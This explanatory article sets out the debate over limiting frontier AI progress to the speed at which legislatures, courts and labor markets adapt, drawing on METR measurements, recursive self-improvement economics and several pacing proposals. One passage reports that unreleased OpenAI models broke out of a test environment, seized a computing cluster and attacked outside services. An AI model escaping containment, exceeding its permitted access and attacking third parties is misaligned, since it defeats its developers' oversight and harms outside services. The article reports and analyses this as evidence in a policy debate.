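# Institutional adaptation speed as a benchmark for pacing transformative AI

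## What it means to pace AI by the speed of institutions

Pacing AI means deliberately limiting how fast its capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. A pacing policy needs a target rate of progress. One proposal is that AI should advance no faster than institutions have absorbed earlier technologies. Institutions here are organizations or settled sets of rules that govern behavior, most importantly legislatures, regulators, courts and labor markets. The proposal concerns transformative AI, a loose term for systems whose effect on society would rival that of the Industrial Revolution.

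In an opinion article for the South African news site Daily Maverick, a writer who works in AI research criticizes public planning for assuming that workers will retrain and companies will adjust as they did before. Research capacity and credible evaluation of AI systems take years to build, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows its development. The writer grants that such forecasts may well be wrong, but objects to plans that would work only if they are wrong.

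### Older forms of the worry

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave this mismatch its first well-known name, "cultural lag", in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that material culture, such as machines and buildings, usually changes before the customs, laws and beliefs by which people deal with it, and he called the interval before these catch up a lag. One of his examples was industrial injury. Machinery was maiming large numbers of American workers decades before states began to pass lasting workers' compensation laws around 1911. Until then, an injured worker had to sue the employer under common-law rules better suited to a small workshop than a steel mill. Ogburn assumed that historians can date the beginning and end of a lag, and the benchmark for AI depends on the same assumption. The assumption is contestable because somebody has to decide what counts as having caught up, and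 a union may consider a compensation law inadequate even if an employer thinks it settles the matter.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, changing course is easy, but nobody knows what the harms will be. By the time the harms are clear, firms have built around the technology, households depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. He noted that a British royal commission in the 1900s considered dust from untarred roads the motor car's most serious problem. Because he had little faith in better forecasting, he favored decisions that people could easily reverse once they learned more.

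The dilemma only partly supports pacing. Slower development extends the early period when a technology is easy to control. But where harms come to light only through use, it also delays the evidence, and institutions could have learned little by the end of the extra years.

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 volume edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, popularized the phrase "pacing problem" for the observation that technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. Marchant, a law professor, saw two causes. Statutes tend to describe a technology as it stood when the legislature wrote them, and legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower. If he was right about the second cause, the gap would widen even if technology advanced at a steady speed. The shared word causes some confusion, because pacing AI is a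 policy and the pacing problem is a description of the gap. Much of the legal writing on the problem seeks quicker or more flexible law rather than changes to the technology.

### What an adaptation lag is

An adaptation lag is the time from a technology's arrival to a working institutional response to it. It has three parts, similar to those Milton Friedman described in 1948 for the timing of economic policy. The recognition lag lasts until people notice the problem. The decision lag lasts from then until an institution adopts a response. The effect lag lasts from adoption until the response changes what happens in the world.

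Leaded gasoline is a useful case because its dates are well established, but the boundaries between the stages of the response are unclear. It went on sale in the United States in 1923. The Environmental Protection Agency issued rules to cut its lead content in 1973, and a ban on its sale for road vehicles took effect in 1996. The whole process took 73 years, including 23 after the decision (fewer if one counts only to the late 1980s, when most of the lead had gone). The first fifty years are harder to divide between recognizing the problem and deciding to act. Physicians warned of the danger at a federal conference in 1925, but the geochemist Clair Patterson made the case that industrial lead had contaminated the whole population in 1965. The government took 48 years to decide if recognition is dated to 1925, but only eight if it is dated to 1965.

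The division matters in practice for AI because different remedies shorten different parts of the delay. Closer monitoring of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) would shorten the time it takes to recognize a problem. It would not help a legislature that already knows about a problem but cannot agree on what to do.

### How fast AI is moving

The most widely quoted measure of the speed of AI progress is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR first estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revised task set of 2026, estimates that the newer rate is about tenfold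 a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling about every three and a half months; METR's own fit of January 2026 gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

Success half the time is a low bar for real work. Megan Kinniment of METR told IEEE Spectrum that longer tasks typically need higher reliability before the result is useful, so the economic effect could be weaker than the curve suggests. The newsletter Understanding AI objects more broadly that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while much of what people do at work is none of these. It adds that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, solved some of the hardest tasks in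 the set, so METR could not put a firm upper bound on its ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A pacing policy tied to this number would therefore be based on the least information about the models that most needed restraint.

A second gauge, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks (standardized tests for AI) into one scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154 on it. A year later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gain is 20 points in a year, or anywhere from about 16 to 22 given the error range on the older score alone. Epoch AI's trend estimate of September 2026 was lower, at 14 points a year since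 September 2024, and the new record is above the earlier trend.

Epoch AI dates an earlier change of pace to April 2024, when the best score began rising 90 percent faster. It is less clear whether every kind of ability sped up. Of the four metrics Epoch AI examined, three showed faster progress around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, which Epoch AI built from a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. A point on the index also corresponds to no fixed change outside the tests, so nobody can say how a 20-point gain would affect a court's caseload or a town's payroll.

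The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its people. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public support for this conclusion is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to build a model, did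 not explain the change.

The doubling is less certain than that interval suggests. The estimate covers one company and tasks that are easy to verify. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analytical choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight. However, further automation of research could push the rate up again.

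Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team disagreed on some points.

Unreleased models can lengthen the recognition lag. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump in early 2026 and otherwise no change in the rate. The acceleration becomes visible once internal models are included. A regulator who relies on released products would have noticed it late, or not at all. Even the company may have been slow to notice. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section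 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### Recursive self-improvement

METR attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae puts the share at around 80 percent, which is a very uncertain guess. Using AI systems to build more capable ones is called recursive self-improvement, but the term's meaning varies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses it for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, while The Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs its own successor with no human help. Recursive self-improvement is already happening in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research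 tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, but people remained central to the work.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace the disputed term with a condition that one can test. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it need not follow, because discoveries may get harder to make as they accumulate. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with the number of researchers and the supply of computing power held fixed. In their basic model the answer depends on three quantities:

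- *s*, the percentage change in the flow of new algorithmic improvements when existing algorithms are 1 percent more efficient;
- *m*, the percentage gain in model capability from algorithms that are 1 percent more efficient;
- *r*, the percentage gain in the flow of new improvements from models that are 1 percent more capable.

Progress accelerates by itself if *s* + *m* × *r* is greater than 1. The product *m* × *r* represents the loop in which better algorithms lead to better models, which lead to better algorithms. If the sum is below 1, growth gradually fades unless people add researchers or computing power. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *s* alone is well below 1, so whether progress accelerates by itself depends on the loop.

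Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for acceleration in AI research to sustain itself, each added point on the Epoch index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the increase per point since coding agents arrived has been 9 percent, and that it is rising. Their calculation dates from September 2026, before METR's assessment, but the two are compatible because AI can double the speed of research without the acceleration sustaining itself.

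Acceleration matters because an adaptation lag is measured in calendar time, and the amount of AI progress made in that time can change. Suppose a regulator needs two years to write a rule. If the time horizon grew tenfold a year, it would be a hundred times longer when the rule appeared than when work on it began. If the exponential growth rate doubled after the first year, it would be a thousand times longer. No present test could verify horizons that long, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

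### The question

If governments or companies could control the pace of frontier AI, should they set it by how fast institutions adapt? This question leaves aside whether anyone could enforce a limit on rival firms and countries, which is a serious but separate dispute. Historians and economists can study how long institutions took to adapt in the past, but whether society should wait that long again is a judgment that depends on what it would lose and gain by waiting.

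Some people think AI should advance no faster than the institutions that govern it and the workers it affects can adapt, a view close to that of an open letter by AI company employees in July 2026. Others would set no deliberate limit, because delay withholds benefits and early rules may be bad. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump both opposed a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. A third group would pace AI by safety research, holding back new capabilities until there are reliable ways to prevent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has written essays along these lines. A fourth group would instead speed up the institutions, through faster rulemaking, better-staffed agencies and perhaps the use of AI.

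## The case for holding AI to a speed institutions can follow

"AI is progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for," wrote Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, on signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter by AI company employees. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, commented that AI might come to advance far faster than societies and states can adapt. The argument behind such remarks is that people make a new technology tolerable through inspections, lawsuits, elections, retraining and wage bargaining, most of which take months or years however clever the participants are. If the technology speeds up and these processes do not, more of it goes into use before anyone has worked out rules for it, so people who hold this view would rather delay the technology.

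### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) presents a thought experiment in which the discoveries, inventions and political movements of 1925 to 2025 all happen in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts seven months, and thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year.

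If the Cuban Missile Crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

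If everything sped up tenfold, including thinking and talking, history would take the same course in less time. Kennedy's 20 minutes would feel to him like more than three hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this and offer a second version, in which technology keeps its historical speed but people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of an ordinary waking day. If technology moves *k* times as fast as before and institutions move *j* times as fast, institutions have *j*/*k* as much time for each new development as they once did. If institutions tripled their speed while technology sped up tenfold, they would be in the position of people awake for five hours a day.

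The argument depends mainly on technology speeding up much more than the people and institutions that deal with it, and on hurried choices being important and hard to undo. The exact factor of ten matters less, since a speed-up of three or four times would also badly cut the time for deliberation. MacAskill and Moorhouse put growth in global research effort at less than 5 percent a year, and estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that done by people. Once the AI share rivals the human share, total research effort would grow much faster than it does now. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments.

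They rely more on examples when discussing institutions. In late 2020, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the agency must give 15 days' public notice of such a meeting. The example is fair, but the agency still authorized the vaccine within a year of the first outbreak, far sooner than any earlier vaccine for a new disease.

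MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend early preparation. They do not conclude that AI should slow down, and they say they are not arguing that faster progress would be worse. Anyone who uses their thought experiment to support a pace limit also has to argue that preparation will not be enough and that hurried decisions would do more damage than waiting.

### How speed itself does harm

If a harm depends only on what AI can do, slower progress just postpones it. The case for pacing therefore depends on harms that would be smaller if the same capabilities arrived over a longer period. Cunningham and colleagues suggest several when they discuss what an acceleration would mean for the world.

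The cost of moving workers between jobs may rise with the speed of the change, partly because faster change leaves less time for workers to retire. Suppose that 2.5 percent of the workers in an occupation retire each year. If demand for their work halves over 28 years, employers can shrink the workforce by not replacing those who retire. If demand halves in three years, retirements account for only about 7 of every 50 lost jobs, and the other 43 people have to look for new work at the same time. Some economists argue that speed raised the cost of the "China shock", the loss of American manufacturing jobs after imports from China surged in the 2000s. The China shock is imperfect evidence, though, because it was also large and hit particular towns hardest, so economists can't attribute all the damage to speed.

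The next mechanism is institutional inertia. Cunningham and colleagues expect that regulatory capacity, democratic procedures, legal frameworks and infrastructure might all lag behind rapidly growing AI capabilities. Some of this slowness has a purpose. Agencies take public comments on draft rules so that the people affected can find mistakes, and an agency that shortens the comment period saves time partly by leaving mistakes in the rule.

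Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make a related argument in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay for Anthropic's research institute. They draw on Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the steps nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole process. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. Favaro and Clark think such bottlenecks will still set the pace at which life changes for most people.

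The case for a limit is partly weakened by the fact that slow institutions already control the pace of some uses of AI. A new medicine, for example, has to wait for its regulator whether a person or a machine thought of it. A limit matters more for uses of AI that need nobody's permission. According to the Anthropic essay, the company's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. The bottleneck in defense moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them, and an attacker with a similar model could exploit them before they were patched.

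Cunningham and colleagues think fast change may also temporarily give political elites more power, which those elites could use to capture institutions. If a government could cheaply watch its whole population two years before the courts ruled on the practice, it would have two years to replace the judges. A separate worry is that a small lead in technical skill could let one company or country do far more than its rivals. Cunningham and colleagues present these effects as possibilities and have not measured them.

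### Why trial and error needs time between errors

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to get through. The two governments agreed to set up a direct telegraph link eight months later, in June 1963, which was quick for a superpower agreement. If technology had been moving ten times as fast, nearly seven years' worth of new weapons would have appeared in those eight months, and a telegraph link might no longer have been much help.

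An institution learns from a mistake only after the harm appears, somebody traces its cause, officials change a rule, and enough time passes to see whether the new rule works. If this takes three years and a new generation of AI models appears every six months, six generations will arrive before the first lesson is complete, and officials may have learned how to regulate a model that nobody uses any more. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the usual kind of institutional learning, which can take a human lifetime, to be too slow. How much this matters depends on whether lessons from one generation apply to the next. Seat-belt laws remained useful as new cars came out, and some rules for AI, such as a duty to report serious accidents, might last just as well.

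More time also helps little if the first mistake is irreversible. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues that evaluating a danger after the event does not work in such cases, and calls for outside assessors to estimate the risk in advance. One of its proposals would still give society more time to learn. Companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The public would then probably get to use a new model before its developer could use it to build the next one. Currently, developers can use their best models in research for months while outsiders know little about them.

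### What the letter and the Anthropic essay ask for

Neither of these appeals is a request for an immediate slowdown. The letter's 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They want the option of buying time, and explain that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

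In the Anthropic essay, Favaro and Clark likewise want the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. They expect Anthropic would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. An agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. It would also be hard to police, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

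The reasons for wanting more time differ. The main danger raised in the letter is one of technical safety, that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems. The signatories also say that society may need time to strengthen oversight, but the letter does not mention legislatures, courts or jobs. The personal comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* vary more. Zhao, Chan and Edward Hughes of the company Inherent worry about society's readiness, and Hughes writes that it takes time to understand how large numbers of people use advanced AI together. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and his colleague Micah Carroll fears that work against misuse and misalignment will fall behind. Signing the letter therefore does not commit anyone to the view that institutions should set the pace.

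The Anthropic essay combines both reasons in one sentence, where the purpose of a slowdown is to let "societal structures and alignment research" keep up. The two could take very different amounts of time. Even if a company proved tomorrow that a model was perfectly safe, the model could still put most of a town's bookkeepers out of work by the end of the year. Quick regulators and generous retraining would not make a country any safer from a model that deceived its own developers. Favaro and Clark presumably want to wait for both, but they do not explain how anyone would know that societal structures had caught up.

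### Whether Plan A names a pace

The most detailed plan for a slower transition is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay "gives society more time to prepare" and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. Another co-author, Thomas Larsen, wanted the development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. A summary of Kokotajlo's interview in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the aim as progress at "a more historic pace". These aims sound close to pacing AI by how fast institutions can adapt.

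The reasoning behind the dates is different, at least as the blogger Scott Alexander explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander contributed some of the writing to Plan A but gives his own opinion here. From the early 2030s, the two governments raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the top human geniuses. The principle is to go as fast as possible without compromising on safety.

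Alexander gives several reasons why the delay should last only a decade or two. The agreement might collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Roughly 1.5 percent of computing chips could escape inspection, and a secret project using them might become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous models. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would also remain possible while the world waited for AI that might help prevent them. These reasons all concern how long a delay can safely last, rather than how long a legislature or a labor market needs to adapt.

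Plan A requires institutions to move extraordinarily fast. In Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, governments pay every citizen a yearly dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033, when it begins, to $1.6 million by 2035. Plan A hopes that trustworthy AI advisers would help voters and politicians make such decisions. Alexander calls this part of the plan a "pleasant fantasy" and grants that readers may be skeptical. Someone who wanted AI to advance only as fast as institutions absorbed electricity would have to reject the plan.

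*How to pace the US frontier* proposes firmer numbers. Developers might have to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research. But here too the AI Futures Project concentrates on existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and mentions job loss and social disruption in a footnote as other reasons to slow down.

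### What the view has to show

Supporters of the institutional yardstick therefore still need evidence from past technologies that adaptation lags were long, hard to shorten, and seriously harmful. A limit based on short lags would hardly slow AI. If lags were easy to shorten, hiring more regulators might be better than holding back a useful technology. A long delay does not prove that a lag was hard to shorten. Leaded gasoline stayed on sale in the United States for 73 years, but its manufacturers defended it for much of that time, so the length of the delay does not show how quickly a willing government could have acted. Finally, if societies usually repaired the damage later at modest expense, even a lag of several decades would be a weak reason to make people wait for AI.

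## The case against a deliberate limit

Opponents of a limit often agree that institutions are slow, and some base their case on it. The best-known version is *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. They would also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

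### Slow adoption as a brake

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and people's adoption of those applications each move on their own timescale. Narayanan's slide talk for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, uses programming as an example. Large language models are the method, and a code editor with built-in AI is the product. Individuals start making simple apps with it, and wider changes in how people and organizations work come last.

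The later stages are slower. In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's reasoning models almost a year after the first release. Use rose sharply only when ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from not modernizing is plain. In an essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they write that the speed of "human, organizational, and institutional change" limits diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and public bodies.

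They conclude that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so people have many opportunities to shape them and less reason to "fret" about how quickly capabilities grow. They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, because a better technical design cannot remove a limit that lies outside the system. If they are right, a policy limiting AI to the speed of institutions is largely unnecessary, since institutions already impose that limit.

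This brake mostly did not apply to chatbots, since nobody needed permission to start confiding in one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that most observers did not foresee AI companions, or the delusions that some people developed while talking to flattering chatbots. They do not claim these effects are harmless. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that their argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

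### Harms that need no adoption

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI would change the labor market slowly, but thought its risks in hacking and biology justified extraordinary government measures. Kapoor and Narayanan replied later that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, conceding that an attacker does not have to wait for any organization to adopt AI.

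Kapoor and Narayanan therefore rely on a separate argument about misuse, that society can become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Programs that anyone can download have for years been far better than people at finding software flaws, and they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting AI models would gain a few months at most before rivals and freely downloadable models caught up. They also recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

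Some opponents of a deliberate limit acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that American government has accumulated so many veto points that it has done little to build resilience. Building resilience therefore depends on the same slow institutions that worry supporters of pacing. If Congress cannot pay for hospital defenses before attackers have the new tools, delaying those tools would at least give hospitals some time.

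An incident in July 2026 also counts against their claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describe how several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Even if use inside OpenAI counts as a form of deployment, it involved no product, customers or change in the law, so the stages that are supposed to slow AI down did not apply.

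AI might also speed up its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND that language models drafted and people checked, sets out both sides of this dispute. Those who expect quick adoption can point to ChatGPT's hundred million users within two months of launch, but they rely mainly on what more capable systems could do. Such systems might adapt to an office's habits, learn on the job and solve the problems that slow their own adoption. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the view that advanced AI would spread slowly. Those who expect slow adoption reply that signing up for a chatbot is very different from reorganizing a business around it, and that regulation, liability and building robots will take time however capable the software is.

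Sarma and colleagues call the evidence mixed and doubt that it will gradually settle the question. Electricity took decades to raise measured productivity, so weak gains today would fit either a slow technology or the early years of a transformative one. If AI did make its own adoption by companies easier, the case for pacing would get stronger, because a capable system might redesign a firm's procedures in a week but could not shorten a notice period set by statute.

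### What waiting would cost

A limit on AI would also delay any benefits AI brings. Fist and Khan mention new cures and abundant robotic labor but give no figure. If AI added one percentage point a year to economic growth, a one-year delay would leave world output about 1 percent lower in every later year while the boost lasted. At today's size of the world economy, that is more than a trillion dollars a year. The one-point boost is only an assumption, and economists disagree widely about the real number.

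In a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which implies an average life of about 1,400 years. If people would otherwise live about 40 more years on average, launching superintelligence at once would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent.

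Nearly all of that result comes from the 1,400 years, and the calculation compares launching now with never launching. A short delay looks much better on the same assumptions. Roughly 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. They would miss the long life if the launch were delayed by a year, but the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom himself finds that in many cases it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

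These calculations also assume that a year's delay at the frontier delays the benefits by a year. The loss is smaller if a new drug spends most of its development time in clinical trials, or if hospitals already have a backlog of AI tools they have not learned to use. The argument from slow adoption therefore weakens the argument that delay forfeits benefits, because the more slow institutions hold back the effects of AI, the less society loses in the near term when developers slow down.

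Fist and Khan add that a temporary limit on using AI to automate AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move engineers and computing power into applied tools such as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. This is plausible, but it depends on companies finding the applied work worth paying for, and Fist and Khan do not estimate how much of the effort would move rather than stop.

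### Whether institutions learn only under pressure

Extra time may be worth little to people who don't yet know what they are preparing for. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of Plan A, published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate but say its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. A legislature with five extra years might easily spend them on the wrong problems. For example, many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but as of September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought this had not happened.

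Kumar (2026) argues against a coordinated pause in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, published in TIME. He is chief executive of Cognizant, an IT services company that earns money by deploying AI in other businesses. In Cognizant's *AI Builder Brief* (2026), he calls his alternative "advance and control" and says firms should start with tasks that have clear outcomes and fast feedback, then build in controls before they expand. This is sensible advice for a company, but it covers the easiest part of the problem. An invoice error shows up within days, but the effects on a profession that has stopped hiring trainees may take years to appear.

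In a harsher version of the argument, institutions adapt only under pressure, so slowing AI would only postpone the pressure and the response. The Knight essay offers some support for this. In it, Kapoor and Narayanan note that people on opposite sides of the AI debate already agree on transparency and auditing, yet the federal government had taken no concrete action by May 2026.

But pressure explains only when an institution starts to respond. Suppose a legislature notices a problem after two generations of AI models have done harm, then needs four years to pass a law and put it into effect. With one generation a year, it notices in year two and the law takes effect in year six, four generations later. At half that speed, it notices in year four and the law takes effect in year eight. The law arrives two years later than at the faster pace, but it is less out of date because AI has advanced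 only two generations since the legislature noticed the problem. The slower pace helps here even though it lengthens the recognition lag, because the decision and effect lags run on calendar time. It would not help if the legislature never responded or could hurry whenever it wanted to.

Waiting for pressure also has dangers. Fist and Khan fear that frightened politicians would pass ill-considered or draconian laws, and give a recently proposed ban on AI data centers as an example. The ban would slow AI research but also block computing power that could serve the rest of the economy. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI advances at the fastest speeds forecasters consider, there may be little time to adjust policy as evidence accumulates. They prefer to prepare for several scenarios.

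### Whether China would slow down

One country's limit may achieve little if its rivals carry on. NDTV's opinion article *The AI Revolution* points out that AI is already part of military power and shortens the time between detecting a threat and responding to it. A country that slowed down alone could therefore fall behind militarily as well as commercially. This risk may limit how long anyone can apply the institutional benchmark, though it does not show that the benchmark is wrong.

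ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, examined what Chinese AI companies would do if American ones slowed down. It estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies had no American ones to follow. The larger figure rests mainly on an Institute for Progress estimate. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. They also pay less for training data by buying it months later, and benefit from published ideas and probably from theft.

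ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would cost less of the American lead than many people think. It considers two policies:

- Limits on computing power or on automated AI research would use up a good part of the lead, but probably not all of it.
- Longer delays before release would probably preserve the lead and might even widen it, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to copy. This would not be pacing in the strict sense, as American labs would keep building at full speed.

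The evidence behind these estimates is thin. It includes some distillation experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nobody outside the labs knows exactly how far ahead the unreleased American models are. American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillation yields by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures held, China would fall further behind, but it would depend less on American progress and so have less reason to slow when America did.

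The length of the slowdown matters more than these details. If American labs halved their pace while Chinese labs kept advancing at the present rate, a 13-month lead would disappear in 26 months. The United States might therefore be able to adopt a limit safely on its own if it lasted only a year or two, but a limit based on institutions that take ten years to adapt would need China's agreement or some other way of slowing Chinese labs.

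### Preparing to slow down without doing it yet

In August 2026, Fist and Khan proposed that the US government prepare for pacing but use it only if automated AI research turns out to pose serious risks. Officials would first specify which research activities are dangerous and set thresholds for them. People who disagree about how far automation will go might still agree on thresholds, since those who expect little automation would expect the limit never to apply.

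If AI crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources out of the dangerous research. Some of those resources would go into spreading existing AI through the economy, and the rest into safer models and greater resilience, such as using AI to fix flaws in widely used software. Meanwhile, the government would require more openness about automated research, improve its ability to understand that research, and invest in technology for verifying what developers do. Fist and Khan expect most of this to be useful even if the risks turn out to be small. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for building government capacity before anyone knows what transformative AI will be able to do.

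The proposal's thresholds would depend on the danger of particular research rather than on past adaptation lags, so a wave of job losses or a backlog in the courts would not trigger them. The proposal might still shorten the lags, because officials who already understand automated research could decide sooner. One reader objected that another of its goals, extending the American lead in AI, would presumably mean speeding up the work that pacing is supposed to restrain. Fist and Khan want a longer lead because it would also give the United States more time to slow down.

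Fist and Khan have not yet said where the thresholds should be. Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make governments reconsider their plans: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither example is precise enough for a law. Fist and Khan also do not say how long policymakers would have to choose a response if AI capabilities kept growing exponentially.

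## The case for letting safety research set the pace

Fist and Khan would restrain AI research only after it crossed a danger threshold. A stricter version of the idea would require developers to show that they understand and control their existing systems before each further advance. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety work takes time, and that developers who lack that time at any stage may go on to build systems that destroy humanity.

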